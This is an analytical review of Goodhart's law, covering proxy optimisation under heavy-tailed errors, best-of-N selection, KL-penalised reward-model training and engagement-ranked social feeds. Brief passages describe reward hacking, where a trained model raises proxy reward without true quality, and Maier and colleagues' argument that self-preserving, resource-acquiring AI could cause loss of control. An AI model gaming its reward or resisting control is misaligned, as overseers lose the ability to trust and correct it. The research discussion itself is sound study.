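Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general result for best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. They assume that an answer's true quality is bounded and that the error in its score is independent of that quality. As N grows, the average quality of the returned answer approaches the best possible value if the errors are normal, plateaus if they have exponential tails, and returns to that of a random answer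 if they are heavy-tailed. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses the same selection method as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one.

Strong selection can backfire even when the measure and the goal are highly correlated overall. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) derive a rough rule for cases where the goal is bounded and the discrepancy between measure and goal follows a power law. By this rule, selecting fewer than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive at a correlation of 0.99, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

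The tail of the goal's distribution also matters. When the goal and the discrepancy both follow power laws, whichever has the thicker tail dominates the highest scores. The proxy becomes an excellent guide at the top if the goal's tail is thicker. Even if the discrepancy's tail is thicker, the decline can come very late. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, it begins only when selection is stricter than about one in four million.

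### Benign, weak and strong forms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify these outcomes by the correlation between M and G among the options with the highest M. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a benign form and redefines the strong and weak forms by what happens to the expected value of G.

| Form | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | no separate form | the correlation goes to zero, but the expected goal still approaches its maximum |
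| Weak | the correlation is near zero, so further optimisation is useless | the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | the correlation is negative, so further optimisation is harmful | the expected goal approaches its minimum |

Majka and El-Mhamdi call the case of two standard normal variables benign, while El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it a very weak Goodhart's law. The exponential column above is weak by both definitions. The power-law column is strong by the 2024 definition, because stricter selection makes the result worse, but weak by the 2025 definition, because the chance of a good option settles at 50% instead of falling to zero. In a training run from *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, the proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, which resembles the weak form.

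### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

Most of these results assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, which is often unrealistic. For example, the nonsense essays that scored well on essay-grading software had large discrepancies because they were worthless.

When errors depend on the goal, selection can cause a decline even without heavy tails. In the example of good and poor options, the errors could be normal and average zero for both groups, but have a standard deviation of 1 for good options and 2 for poor ones. The chance of picking a good option then rises from 50% to 62% at a threshold of 1, returns to 50% at 2, and falls to 25% at 3 and 0.5% at 5. Very high scores come almost entirely from the poor options because their errors vary more. Gui and colleagues prove that, for normal errors whose spread depends on the goal, best-of-N selection converges on the goal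 value whose errors have the largest spread as N grows. If that value is below average, the result is worse than a random choice.

Other kinds of dependence are harmless. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that if G and ξ are jointly normal and G has the larger variance, the expected goal still rises without limit, whatever the correlation between them. For scores above a high threshold m, it is approximately

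(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

where a is the variance of G, b is the variance of ξ and c is their covariance. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this gives the m/2 of the worked example. The formula gives a falling goal only if a + c is negative, but then M and G are negatively correlated from the start, and nobody would have chosen M as a proxy.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which large discrepancies occur mainly where the goal is close to its minimum of zero. Optimising M then drives the goal to zero, and does so faster when the discrepancy's tail is lighter. Tail weight therefore does not reliably indicate danger when the discrepancy and the goal are not independent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a worse example, in which the discrepancy has the same mean and variance at every value of the goal, but a thicker tail at worse values. Optimising the proxy in that case makes the expected goal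 fall without limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulated recommender shows how dependence might arise in practice. The user's stated preferences drift towards whatever the recommender has already shown, and the designers' metric underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate recommenders, the metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the candidate that scored highest on the metric scored only 986 on the goal, less than 2% of the 56,539 achieved by the best candidate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present this as an illustration, not as compelling evidence about real systems.

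### A penalty for straying from the original model

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that learns to predict human ratings and whose output then serves as the metric. Because its predictions are least reliable for unfamiliar text, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

average reward − β × KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become, averaged over the new model's outputs. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

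*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model has a 1/t³ chance of writing an answer with a reward above t. Training could raise that chance to 10/t, and these answers would then add at least 10 to the average reward.

- At t = 1,000, the chance goes from one in a billion to 1%, and the KL is about 0.15.
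- At t = 1,000,000, the chance goes to one in 100,000, and the KL is about 0.0003.

In both cases, the average reward rises by at least 10, while nearly all answers stay the same. If the high rewards are errors, the model is no more useful than before, and the penalty barely increases. By contrast, if rewards were normally distributed, getting a reward above 1,000 in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of about 5,000.

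Kwa and colleagues also prove a favourable result. If the error and the true utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises utility without limit. Their unfavourable theorem shows only that models with high reward, low KL and no extra utility exist. Whether training produces one depends on how it proceeds, and they think it more likely that reward and KL both become large.

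Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested the effect by giving an ordinary reward model an artificially heavy tail. They raised the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign, which preserves the order of all answers. Under the KL penalty, quality as judged by a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Quality was far more stable with a Rényi penalty, which more strongly penalises making individual outputs much more likely. A heavy tail created by stretching the scale affects training on average reward but not best-of-N selection, which uses only the order of the scores.

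### How heavy are real tails?

Researchers have mostly looked at reward models for language models. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models and found scores broadly consistent with light tails, although the results for one were ambiguous on random text. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. Using the best input 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.026, at a KL divergence of about 13. They could search only a tiny part of the possible text, and a light tail in M suggests but does not prove a light tail in ξ.

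Zhang and colleagues likewise describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a model to attack a reward model with sequences that didn't have to be meaningful text, the tail of the rewards became heavier under the KL penalty. A sample of ordinary outputs may therefore miss the part of the tail that matters during optimisation.

Tail estimates are also easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the tails of toxicity scores with an index that is positive for heavy tails and about zero for exponential-like ones. On the original 0-to-1 scale, the index was between 0.9 and 1.2 for four language models. After a transformation that removed the pile-up of scores near 1, it was zero or slightly negative. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model seemed to raise the index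 by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009.

Some recent findings of heavy tails concern quantities other than the difference between a proxy and a goal. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) reports that the distribution of severity for factual and other errors falls off more slowly than an exponential in 17 of 21 open-weight models. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) call a reward distribution heavy-tailed when many answers score close to a fixed maximum, which is nearly the opposite of having rare, enormous values.

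Gui and colleagues checked directly whether the highest-scoring answers were correct, which avoided the need to estimate tail shape. They used 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 candidate answers per question. In 6 of the 65 pairings of model and task, all of which involved writing code, answers in the top eighth by score were correct less often than the average answer. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best when choosing between two answers and had lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy when choosing among 32. With three others, any selection reduced accuracy, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points. On two sets of maths problems with up to 256 answers each, none of four reward models produced a statistically clear decline when given the question along with the answer.

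This is the best available evidence, and it indicates that harmful selection occurs but is uncommon when choosing among up to 32 or 256 answers. It does not rule out a decline with larger pools, since a problem confined to one answer in 10,000 would rarely appear in the pools tested. It also covers only tasks with checkable answers, so it is a poor guide to engagement, medical costs or school results.

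### Does this justify a general limit on optimisation?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that it does, at least for general-purpose AI. Their argument has five steps.

1. Limited data, model size and computing power prevent training from fully satisfying its objective.
2. The objective never fully captures what the developers want, so a discrepancy is inevitable.
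3. The discrepancy can grow in the many directions that the objective leaves open, so it is unlikely to have a thinner tail than the goal. The strong form is therefore "a plausible default".
4. Nobody can find the point of decline in advance, because nobody can write down the goal.
5. If capable systems also tend to preserve themselves and acquire resources, further optimisation risks an irreversible loss of control. Developers should therefore limit it, by stopping early or by restricting the model's capacity.

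The first two steps are sound, but they establish only that ξ is not zero, which is also true in the harmless normal case. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third step. The example with good and poor options contradicts Maier and colleagues' claim that avoiding the strong form requires a discrepancy with a thinner tail than the goal. In that example, the goal is 0 or 1 and has no tail, while the normal discrepancy does, yet stricter selection still brings the chance of a good option close to 100%. The number of open directions does not determine whether the strong form occurs either, because the sum of many small independent errors tends towards a normal distribution in its middle, while its far tail follows the error with the heaviest tail. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover specific families of distributions and that the real tail is unknown, which is a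 reason for caution but not for treating the strong form as the default.

The fourth step is too strong for tasks where people can check a sample of results, as Gui and colleagues did. It is more convincing for broad goals such as satisfying human preferences, but this creates a difficulty for the proposal, because people who can't locate the point of decline can't tell whether a given limit comes before it. A limit also sacrifices value when errors are harmless. In the normal example, stopping at 1,000 options instead of 1,000,000 gives up about a third of the attainable 3.44. The case for a limit therefore depends on how bad a decline would be, and Maier and colleagues' case depends heavily on the loss of control in their fifth step, which the tail theorems do not address.

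## Engagement as a measure of what people want

A platform that ranks by engagement treats what people do as evidence of what they want. Economists call wants inferred from behaviour revealed preferences, and wants that people report when asked stated preferences. Behaviour is much easier to collect, since every visit adds to the log while few users answer surveys. But inferring wants from behaviour assumes that people stop watching or clicking when it is no longer worth their while, and that the log measures how much they value each item as well as whether they chose it. If either assumption is wrong, the platform's estimates of what people want will be systematically wrong.

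### Why YouTube ranked by watch time

Until March 2012, YouTube designed its video suggestions to increase views. It then changed them to favour videos that people kept watching, and in October it announced the same change for search. *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, a YouTube post from that August, explains that counting views had rewarded misleading thumbnails on videos that people opened and then abandoned. The new target was the time a video added to the whole viewing session, including whatever the person watched next. If people watched more, the company wrote, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". The post also mentions more revenue for video makers and YouTube's ambition to compete with the several hours of television that an average household watched each day.

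Watch time corrects a flaw in view counts, which include people who close a video after ten seconds and probably didn't enjoy it. But someone who stays for an hour isn't necessarily glad to have stayed. YouTube reported that the change from views to watch time had produced "less clicking, more watching", which shows that watch time went up but not whether viewers were happier.

In TNW's *'YouTube recommendations are toxic,' says dev who worked on the algorithm* (2019), Guillaume Chaslot, an engineer who had worked on YouTube's recommendations at Google, argues that watch time suits a company that sells advertising but need not reflect what viewers want. He also argues that it favours divisive and sensational videos because they hold attention. *Was this Google Executive deeply misinformed or lying* (2019) reports that people who believe conspiracy theories watch much more YouTube than people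 who trust a variety of media, so a system that maximises time on YouTube can increase that time by promoting videos claiming that the rest of the media lies. Watch time can therefore rise because viewers have lost trust in other media, even if YouTube has not improved.

Google disagreed. It told TNW that its recommendations drew on surveys, likes, dislikes and shares, and that it could not reproduce the results of Chaslot's tool for tracking which videos YouTube recommends. A spokesperson also said the company's own studies found more engagement with quality content. Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside the company thought watch time had rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. Chaslot's tool could at most show what YouTube recommended, not whether viewers regretted watching, and by Chaslot's own account the top recommendations were mostly innocuous. The dispute was therefore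 about whether more watching means more satisfaction, and neither side published evidence that could settle it.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how inferring what users want from their engagement can fail even at a company that cares only about its users. Their example is a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes the host will take it away. If the bowl had held salad instead, refilling it would probably be right.

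Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as two decision-makers: an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. They treat the reflective self's preferences as what the person actually wants.

1. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, based on what a visit is worth on average.
2. While the reflective self is still interested, each item is worth v on average. It also takes up time that would have been worth W elsewhere, for a net value of v − W.
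3. After each item, the reflective self remains interested with probability q. Otherwise it is done, and later items are worth nothing to it.
4. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.
5. Once the reflective self is done, the user leaves at the first item that doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. Every extra item before then costs W.

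If the user visits at all, the averages are

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the person wanted, and the second covers any later items. Raising p increases the number of items and reduces the value. For example, if v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the reflective self wants 10 items on average and gains 1 from each.

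| Moreishness, p | Wanted items | Extra items | Items viewed | Net value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | – | – | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that tested these versions in order would see sessions double in length and then stop altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the version with the most engagement always gives the user a net value of zero. They connect this result to heavy users who quit "cold turkey".

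The platform could also have reached 20 items by making the content interesting for longer. With p = 0 and q = 0.95, the user views 20 items on average and gains 20. The average session is just as long in the other case but is worth nothing to the user, so the platform cannot tell from session lengths alone which kind of change it has made.

Content that is harder to put down is often more enjoyable too. Suppose that v rises with p, from 2 when p = 0 towards 3 as p approaches 1. The value of a visit then rises from 10 to about 14.7 at a session length of about 12 items, but falls to zero at about 30, so session length fails as a proxy for value here too.

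In this model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app and judges the average visit correctly, so optimising engagement can remove all the benefit of an average visit but cannot make it worse than staying away. Users can end up far worse off than with an earlier version of the platform, but no worse off than without it. Concluding that a platform leaves people worse off than having none requires a further assumption, such as that users misjudge how a visit will go or that impulse also leads them to open the app.

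### What a click leaves out

Engagement can be a poor target even when users don't act on impulse. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) show this in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, where users always take the option they value most.

Their platform shows two items at each visit, and the user takes one or neither. Popular items have the same base value for everybody, set here at 1. Niche items are worth −1 to most users, but a small fraction p, the enthusiasts, value them at (1 − p)/p. If 1% of users are enthusiasts, a niche item is worth 99 to each of them and an average of 0 across all users. Each item's value also varies at random around these figures. The platform can identify enthusiasts only after showing them a niche item.

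Besbes and colleagues prove that if enthusiasts are rare enough, showing everyone popular items forever gets the most engagement. This is because an enthusiast who sees two popular items already takes one of them about 84% of the time, so discovering this person's taste could raise that rate to 100% at most. The value of a visit would rise from about 2 to about 99, but engagement doesn't capture that increase because a click is recorded as one click whichever item the person takes.

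The proposed alternative shows each user one popular and one niche item, and switches to popular items only when the user's choices suggest that the niche does not appeal to them. The results depend on how much weight the platform gives to future visits. If each visit counts 1% less than the one before, this policy reduces engagement by 0.12% and raises average user value by 53.4%. If only the current visit counts, it reduces engagement by 10.6% and raises average user value by 29.3%.

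The size of the gain depends heavily on the assumption that enthusiasts love the niche more as they become rarer, so that together they always add about 1 to an average value of about 1.86. Milder enthusiasm would make the gain smaller. The engagement-maximising policy is also cruder than real recommenders, which adjust to individual users. Besbes and colleagues also simulated other distributions of taste, with a platform that did not know them in advance, and the pattern persisted when few users liked the niche. Their work shows that a platform can lose a great deal of value for a negligible gain in engagement, and can recover much of that value by experimenting more, without having to measure it.

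### What Twitter's ranking selected

These models show that engagement and value can diverge. Finding out whether they do requires measuring value separately from engagement. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this for Twitter (now X) without the company's cooperation.

The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, while hiding them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated the tweets from both feeds in random order. They judged which emotions each author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether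 the author expressed hostility towards the other political side, and how the tweet affected their view of each side. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

The chronological feed is the baseline because it reflects which accounts the user chose to follow. If angry tweets are common in both feeds, the user may simply follow angry people. The table shows how the engagement-based feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations (SD) of the chronological feed's ratings.

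| Rating | All tweets that participants rated on it | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | – |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | – | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

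Of the political tweets that Twitter's ranking selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. For hostility towards opponents, the figures were 46% and 38%.

The last row of the table bears most directly on whether behaviour shows what people prefer. Milli and colleagues note that in Twitter's internal experiments, people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based feed, which suggests they preferred it. When asked, users preferred it only slightly overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to stated preference for the feed as a whole, and for political tweets it suggested the opposite of what users said.

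The researchers built a third feed for each person from the same roughly twenty tweets. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and the feed contained the ten highest scorers. Compared with the engagement-based feed, it had more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility. But nearly all the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents. The fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as in the engagement-based feed. The third feed also did not significantly change how readers felt about either side, compared with the engagement-based feed.

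Many tweets had the same score, and the first version had chosen among them at random. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more tweets from their own side. The small pool of tweets limited the method, and Twitter had already selected about half of them for engagement. The pool may have contained few civil posts from political opponents.

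This is good evidence about individual tweets, since the same people rated both feeds without knowing which feed a tweet came from. It is weaker evidence about Twitter users in general, because the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats (56% against 43%) than Twitter users in a national survey, and because rating about twenty tweets one by one is unlike scrolling past them. The study covers a single moment, so it cannot show whether a hostile feed changes anyone's attitudes or wellbeing over time.

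### Replies on X

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, investigated which behaviour was responsible. They studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each person completed a standard questionnaire about 19 values, such as tolerance, tradition and hedonism. A browser extension collected each person's "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they have chosen, and their "For You" feed, which X's algorithm assembles. The researchers scored the values in each post on the same scale as the questionnaire.

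Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match their values, while the posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to go against them.

Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's summary, attributes this to people engaging more with content they disagree with. The researchers' own article, Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, more precisely reports that people mostly responded to posts by liking them and engaged with plenty of posts that shared their values, but their replies often went to posts that clashed with those values. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the algorithm gave them far more weight than likes.

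When replies make up 6.8% of interactions and each counts about 14 times as much as any other interaction, they supply half of the total weight. A feed can then match measured engagement closely without reflecting what the user does most of the time.

The amplified posts were more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans. The researchers attribute this to Democrats objecting more to the posts they reply to, which strengthens the feedback. Epstein told 404 Media that more right-wing content on X might also explain it, and that the question needs further research.

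The study was observational, so the researchers could not change the weight of a reply and see what happened, but X could. After the paper came out in August 2026, Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, said that the algorithm had once favoured replies but no longer did. Bier named the reply predictor as the largest cause of "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke anger to get a response. Bier said that the previous month X had multiplied the predictor's weight by 15 for posts by a user's friends, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Bier gave no data or definition of ragebait, so the figure deserves caution, but the claim fits the explanation from Epstein and colleagues. A reply to a friend is usually conversation, while a reply to a stranger may well be a quarrel, and the change gave different weights to these replies, which the log had recorded as the same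 event.

A post can contradict someone's values without being unwelcome. A person who cares about protecting nature may want to see a post that dismisses climate change so they can answer it. Epstein and colleagues measured whether posts matched people's values, not whether people wanted to see them, so inferring wants from their results is open to question. Milli and colleagues did ask people what they wanted, and their result for political tweets agrees with that inference. Together the two studies provide stronger evidence than either does alone, at least for politics on one platform.

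### Stated preferences are a proxy too

A defender of engagement metrics can reply that surveys are no better. People may report the tastes they would like to have, especially if a researcher will read their answers, and claiming an interest in serious news takes no effort. The difference between what people say they want and what they click on might then come from flattering survey answers, and the clicks might be more accurate.

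In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave Americans in their late teens and early twenties one minute with a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and told them to react instinctively. Participants then saw eight more posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among those posts according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but did not engage with those sources any more than with low-quality ones.

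The final sample was only 20 people, and the researchers deliberately left out anyone who showed no gap. They also defined the gap broadly, counting anyone who engaged with a low-quality post after giving that kind of content one coin or none. Someone who spread the ten coins as evenly as possible would give one coin to six of the eight posts, and could easily meet this definition without feeling any conflict. The study is therefore better evidence of how people explain the gap than of how common it is. One participant had liked a single conspiracy post and was then shown many more. In Mozilla Foundation research, YouTube users similarly described "guilty pleasures", clickbait and accidental clicks that they did not want to influence their recommendations.

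To reduce the influence of self-image, Kim and colleagues asked their 20 participants to design a news feed for a fictional person: a liberal activist, an undecided free thinker or a young conservative. The resulting feeds put trustworthy sources at the top, and resembled a feed ranked by engagement even less than randomly ordered feeds did. Designing for someone else removes a reason to show off, but it also means participants judge what that person ought to see rather than what they want themselves, and people may hold others to a higher standard.

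What people say they want seems to depend on how they are asked. Kim's participants built feeds with about as much political variety as the engagement-ranked one, while Milli's participants, who rated real tweets for themselves, mostly removed posts from the other political side. Some of this difference arose because Kim and colleagues had deliberately assembled a politically mixed set of posts. Both ways of asking are reasonable, but a platform that ranked by either one would still be using a proxy with its own errors.

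Self-image does not explain everything. If Milli's participants had been trying to look fair-minded, we would expect them to reject attacks on their opponents as well as attacks on their own side, but they kept the attacks on their opponents. This also complicates the idea of two selves, because some of the partisanship that critics blame on impulse apparently remains when people reflect. Nor does self-image easily explain why results for political tweets differed from those for other tweets in the same survey, unless people find political anger especially embarrassing to admit to.

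Flaws in surveys also do not make engagement a more accurate measure of what people want. The two measures go wrong for different reasons. Impulse and missing information about intensity distort engagement, while self-image and the wording of the question distort what people say. Each measure therefore supports the other when they agree, as they roughly did for Twitter's feed as a whole. A large disagreement suggests that at least one of them is wrong, and such disagreements are not rare. For instance, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that feeds ranked by the values users chose differed substantially from engagement-driven ones.

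The choices people make about their own future behaviour avoid much of both problems. Chaslot admits to still clicking on "stupid" videos, and uses a browser extension that hides YouTube's recommendations. Twitter users could switch to the chronological feed. People who do either give something up to act on a preference rather than just stating it, and they do so before the next tempting post appears. Such choices would test the two-selves model better than session length or a survey answer, but neither Milli's team nor Epstein's measured them.

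## What field experiments show about harm from engagement ranking

Milli and colleagues asked people to rate individual posts, which shows what a ranking selects but not how weeks of using it affect people. Field experiments measure those effects by randomly assigning people to different feeds on a platform they already use and comparing the groups afterwards. The simplest alternative to engagement ranking is a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. Platforms used chronological feeds before they introduced ranking, so comparing the two is a rough test of whether ranking made people worse off.

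Most of these experiments measure affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. Researchers often measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each side from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

### Three months of newest-first on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to replace some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. The sample was about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton University's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* that people with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active there.

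The chronological feed also changed what people saw, partly for the worse. It showed them more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook the share from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. Politically like-minded sources supplied 48.1% of the chronological feed, compared with 53.7% of the ranked one. Sources from the other side supplied 18.7%, compared with 20.7%.

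The two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarisation, positions on issues, political knowledge or turnout. By the starting-point standard, this is good evidence against a large, quick political harm from ranking. It doesn't show whether people found their time on the ranked feed more or less worthwhile.

The experiments could have missed small effects. Cunningham (2023) calculates that the confidence intervals for polarisation extended about 0.03 SD either side of the estimates, and that people answered the survey after about a month and a half on average. Cunningham guesses that social media's total effect could be 10 or 20 times what such an experiment measures, because the experiment briefly changes one person's feed while friends and family keep theirs. An undetected effect of 0.03 SD would then imply a total effect of 0.3 to 0.6 SD, roughly a quarter to a half of the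 1.1 SD or so by which affective polarisation in the United States rose over 40 years.

That multiplier is very uncertain, and Cunningham has other reasons to doubt that social media caused most of the rise. Polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to be online, and other countries show no consistent increase.

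The contrast between the groups was also weaker than it looks. Iyer reports that people with chronological feeds spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube, so some of them switched from one ranked service to another. Meta's involvement is another reason for caution. Michael Wagner, the academic who monitored the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

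### Switching ranking on and off at X

Guess and colleagues removed ranking from the feeds of people who already had it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did the same, and also added ranking for people who had been using a chronological feed. They could do this without the company's involvement because X let users choose between a chronological tab and a ranked one. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned tab for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had used the chronological feed before the experiment and 3,759 had used the ranked feed.

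The table gives the effect of each switch in standard deviations, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
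| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Among people who switched to the ranked feed, 25.2% thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The shifts appear to come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

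The researchers also compared the first 100 posts that each tab would have shown to several hundred participants. The average post had 2,781 likes in the chronological feed and 13,212 in the ranked feed. Political activists wrote 21.5% of the chronological posts and 27.3% of the ranked ones, while the share from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. The share of conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, and that of liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%.

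Whether a move towards conservative opinions counts as harm depends on one's politics, but it is at least a large side effect of a setting that most users never chose, since the ranked feed was the default. It is also uncertain whether optimising engagement caused the move. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, who can change the algorithm at any time. An earlier study found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company, but this finding does not separate the effect of engagement from that of all the other factors in the ranking.

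Switching ranking on raised engagement but did not detectably change how satisfied people were with their lives. A company that took the extra engagement as a sign of happier users would have been reading too much into it. This is "worse" by the second standard, under which the outcome falls short of what the metric indicates. But the experiment did not find that the ranked feed made people less happy than the feed they had before. Life satisfaction is also a blunt measure, and seven weeks on a different tab would have to affect people a great deal to change it.

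Gauthier and colleagues argue that ranking leads people to follow new accounts, which then stay in their chronological feeds. This would explain why switching ranking on changed opinions but switching it off did not. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. In the smaller group that shared their feeds, the chronological feeds of people who had switched contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts.

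This is probably only part of the explanation, because the difference in following involves fewer than 4 people in 100. Switching ranking off also showed people more posts from liberal and conservative news outlets, yet their opinions stayed the same. Some opinions may persist once people have formed them. The two groups may also differ in ways the researchers could not observe, since choosing the chronological feed took a deliberate step. If the people who took that step react unusually strongly to ranked content, the effect on them would overstate the effect on everyone else.

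The same explanation could reconcile the Meta result with experiments that paid people to leave Facebook. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 that found lower political polarisation among those who left. Cunningham disputes that reading. The largest change was in answers to a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party, and without that question the effect on the polarisation index halves and is no longer significant. The experiment found no significant effect on affective polarisation. People who leave Facebook lose friends' messages and photos as well as the ranking, so even a clear effect would not show how much of it came from ranking.

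### Removing hostile posts

Replacing a whole ranking changes many things at once. Other researchers have kept the platform's feed and changed only how much hostility it contains.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment run on X in the summer of 2024. *Science* published the study in 2025. A browser extension intercepted each participant's ranked feed, and a language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence. A post with at least four counted as hostile. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. For the first three days, the extension changed nothing. For the next week, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added extra ones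 for others. The experiment was completed by 1,256 people.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate these changes to about three years of the national trend. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first. When answering questions inserted in the feed, people also reported about 5 points less anger, out of 100, if they saw fewer hostile posts and about 5 points more if they saw extra ones. These differences in emotion were no longer significant in the survey after the experiment.

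This experiment is the clearest evidence that the choice of posts in a feed can change how people feel about their opponents. It is relevant to the best-attainable standard because a browser extension was enough to build a feed that produced less animosity. The experiment did not compare X's ranking with a chronological feed, so it cannot show that the ranking made anyone more hostile.

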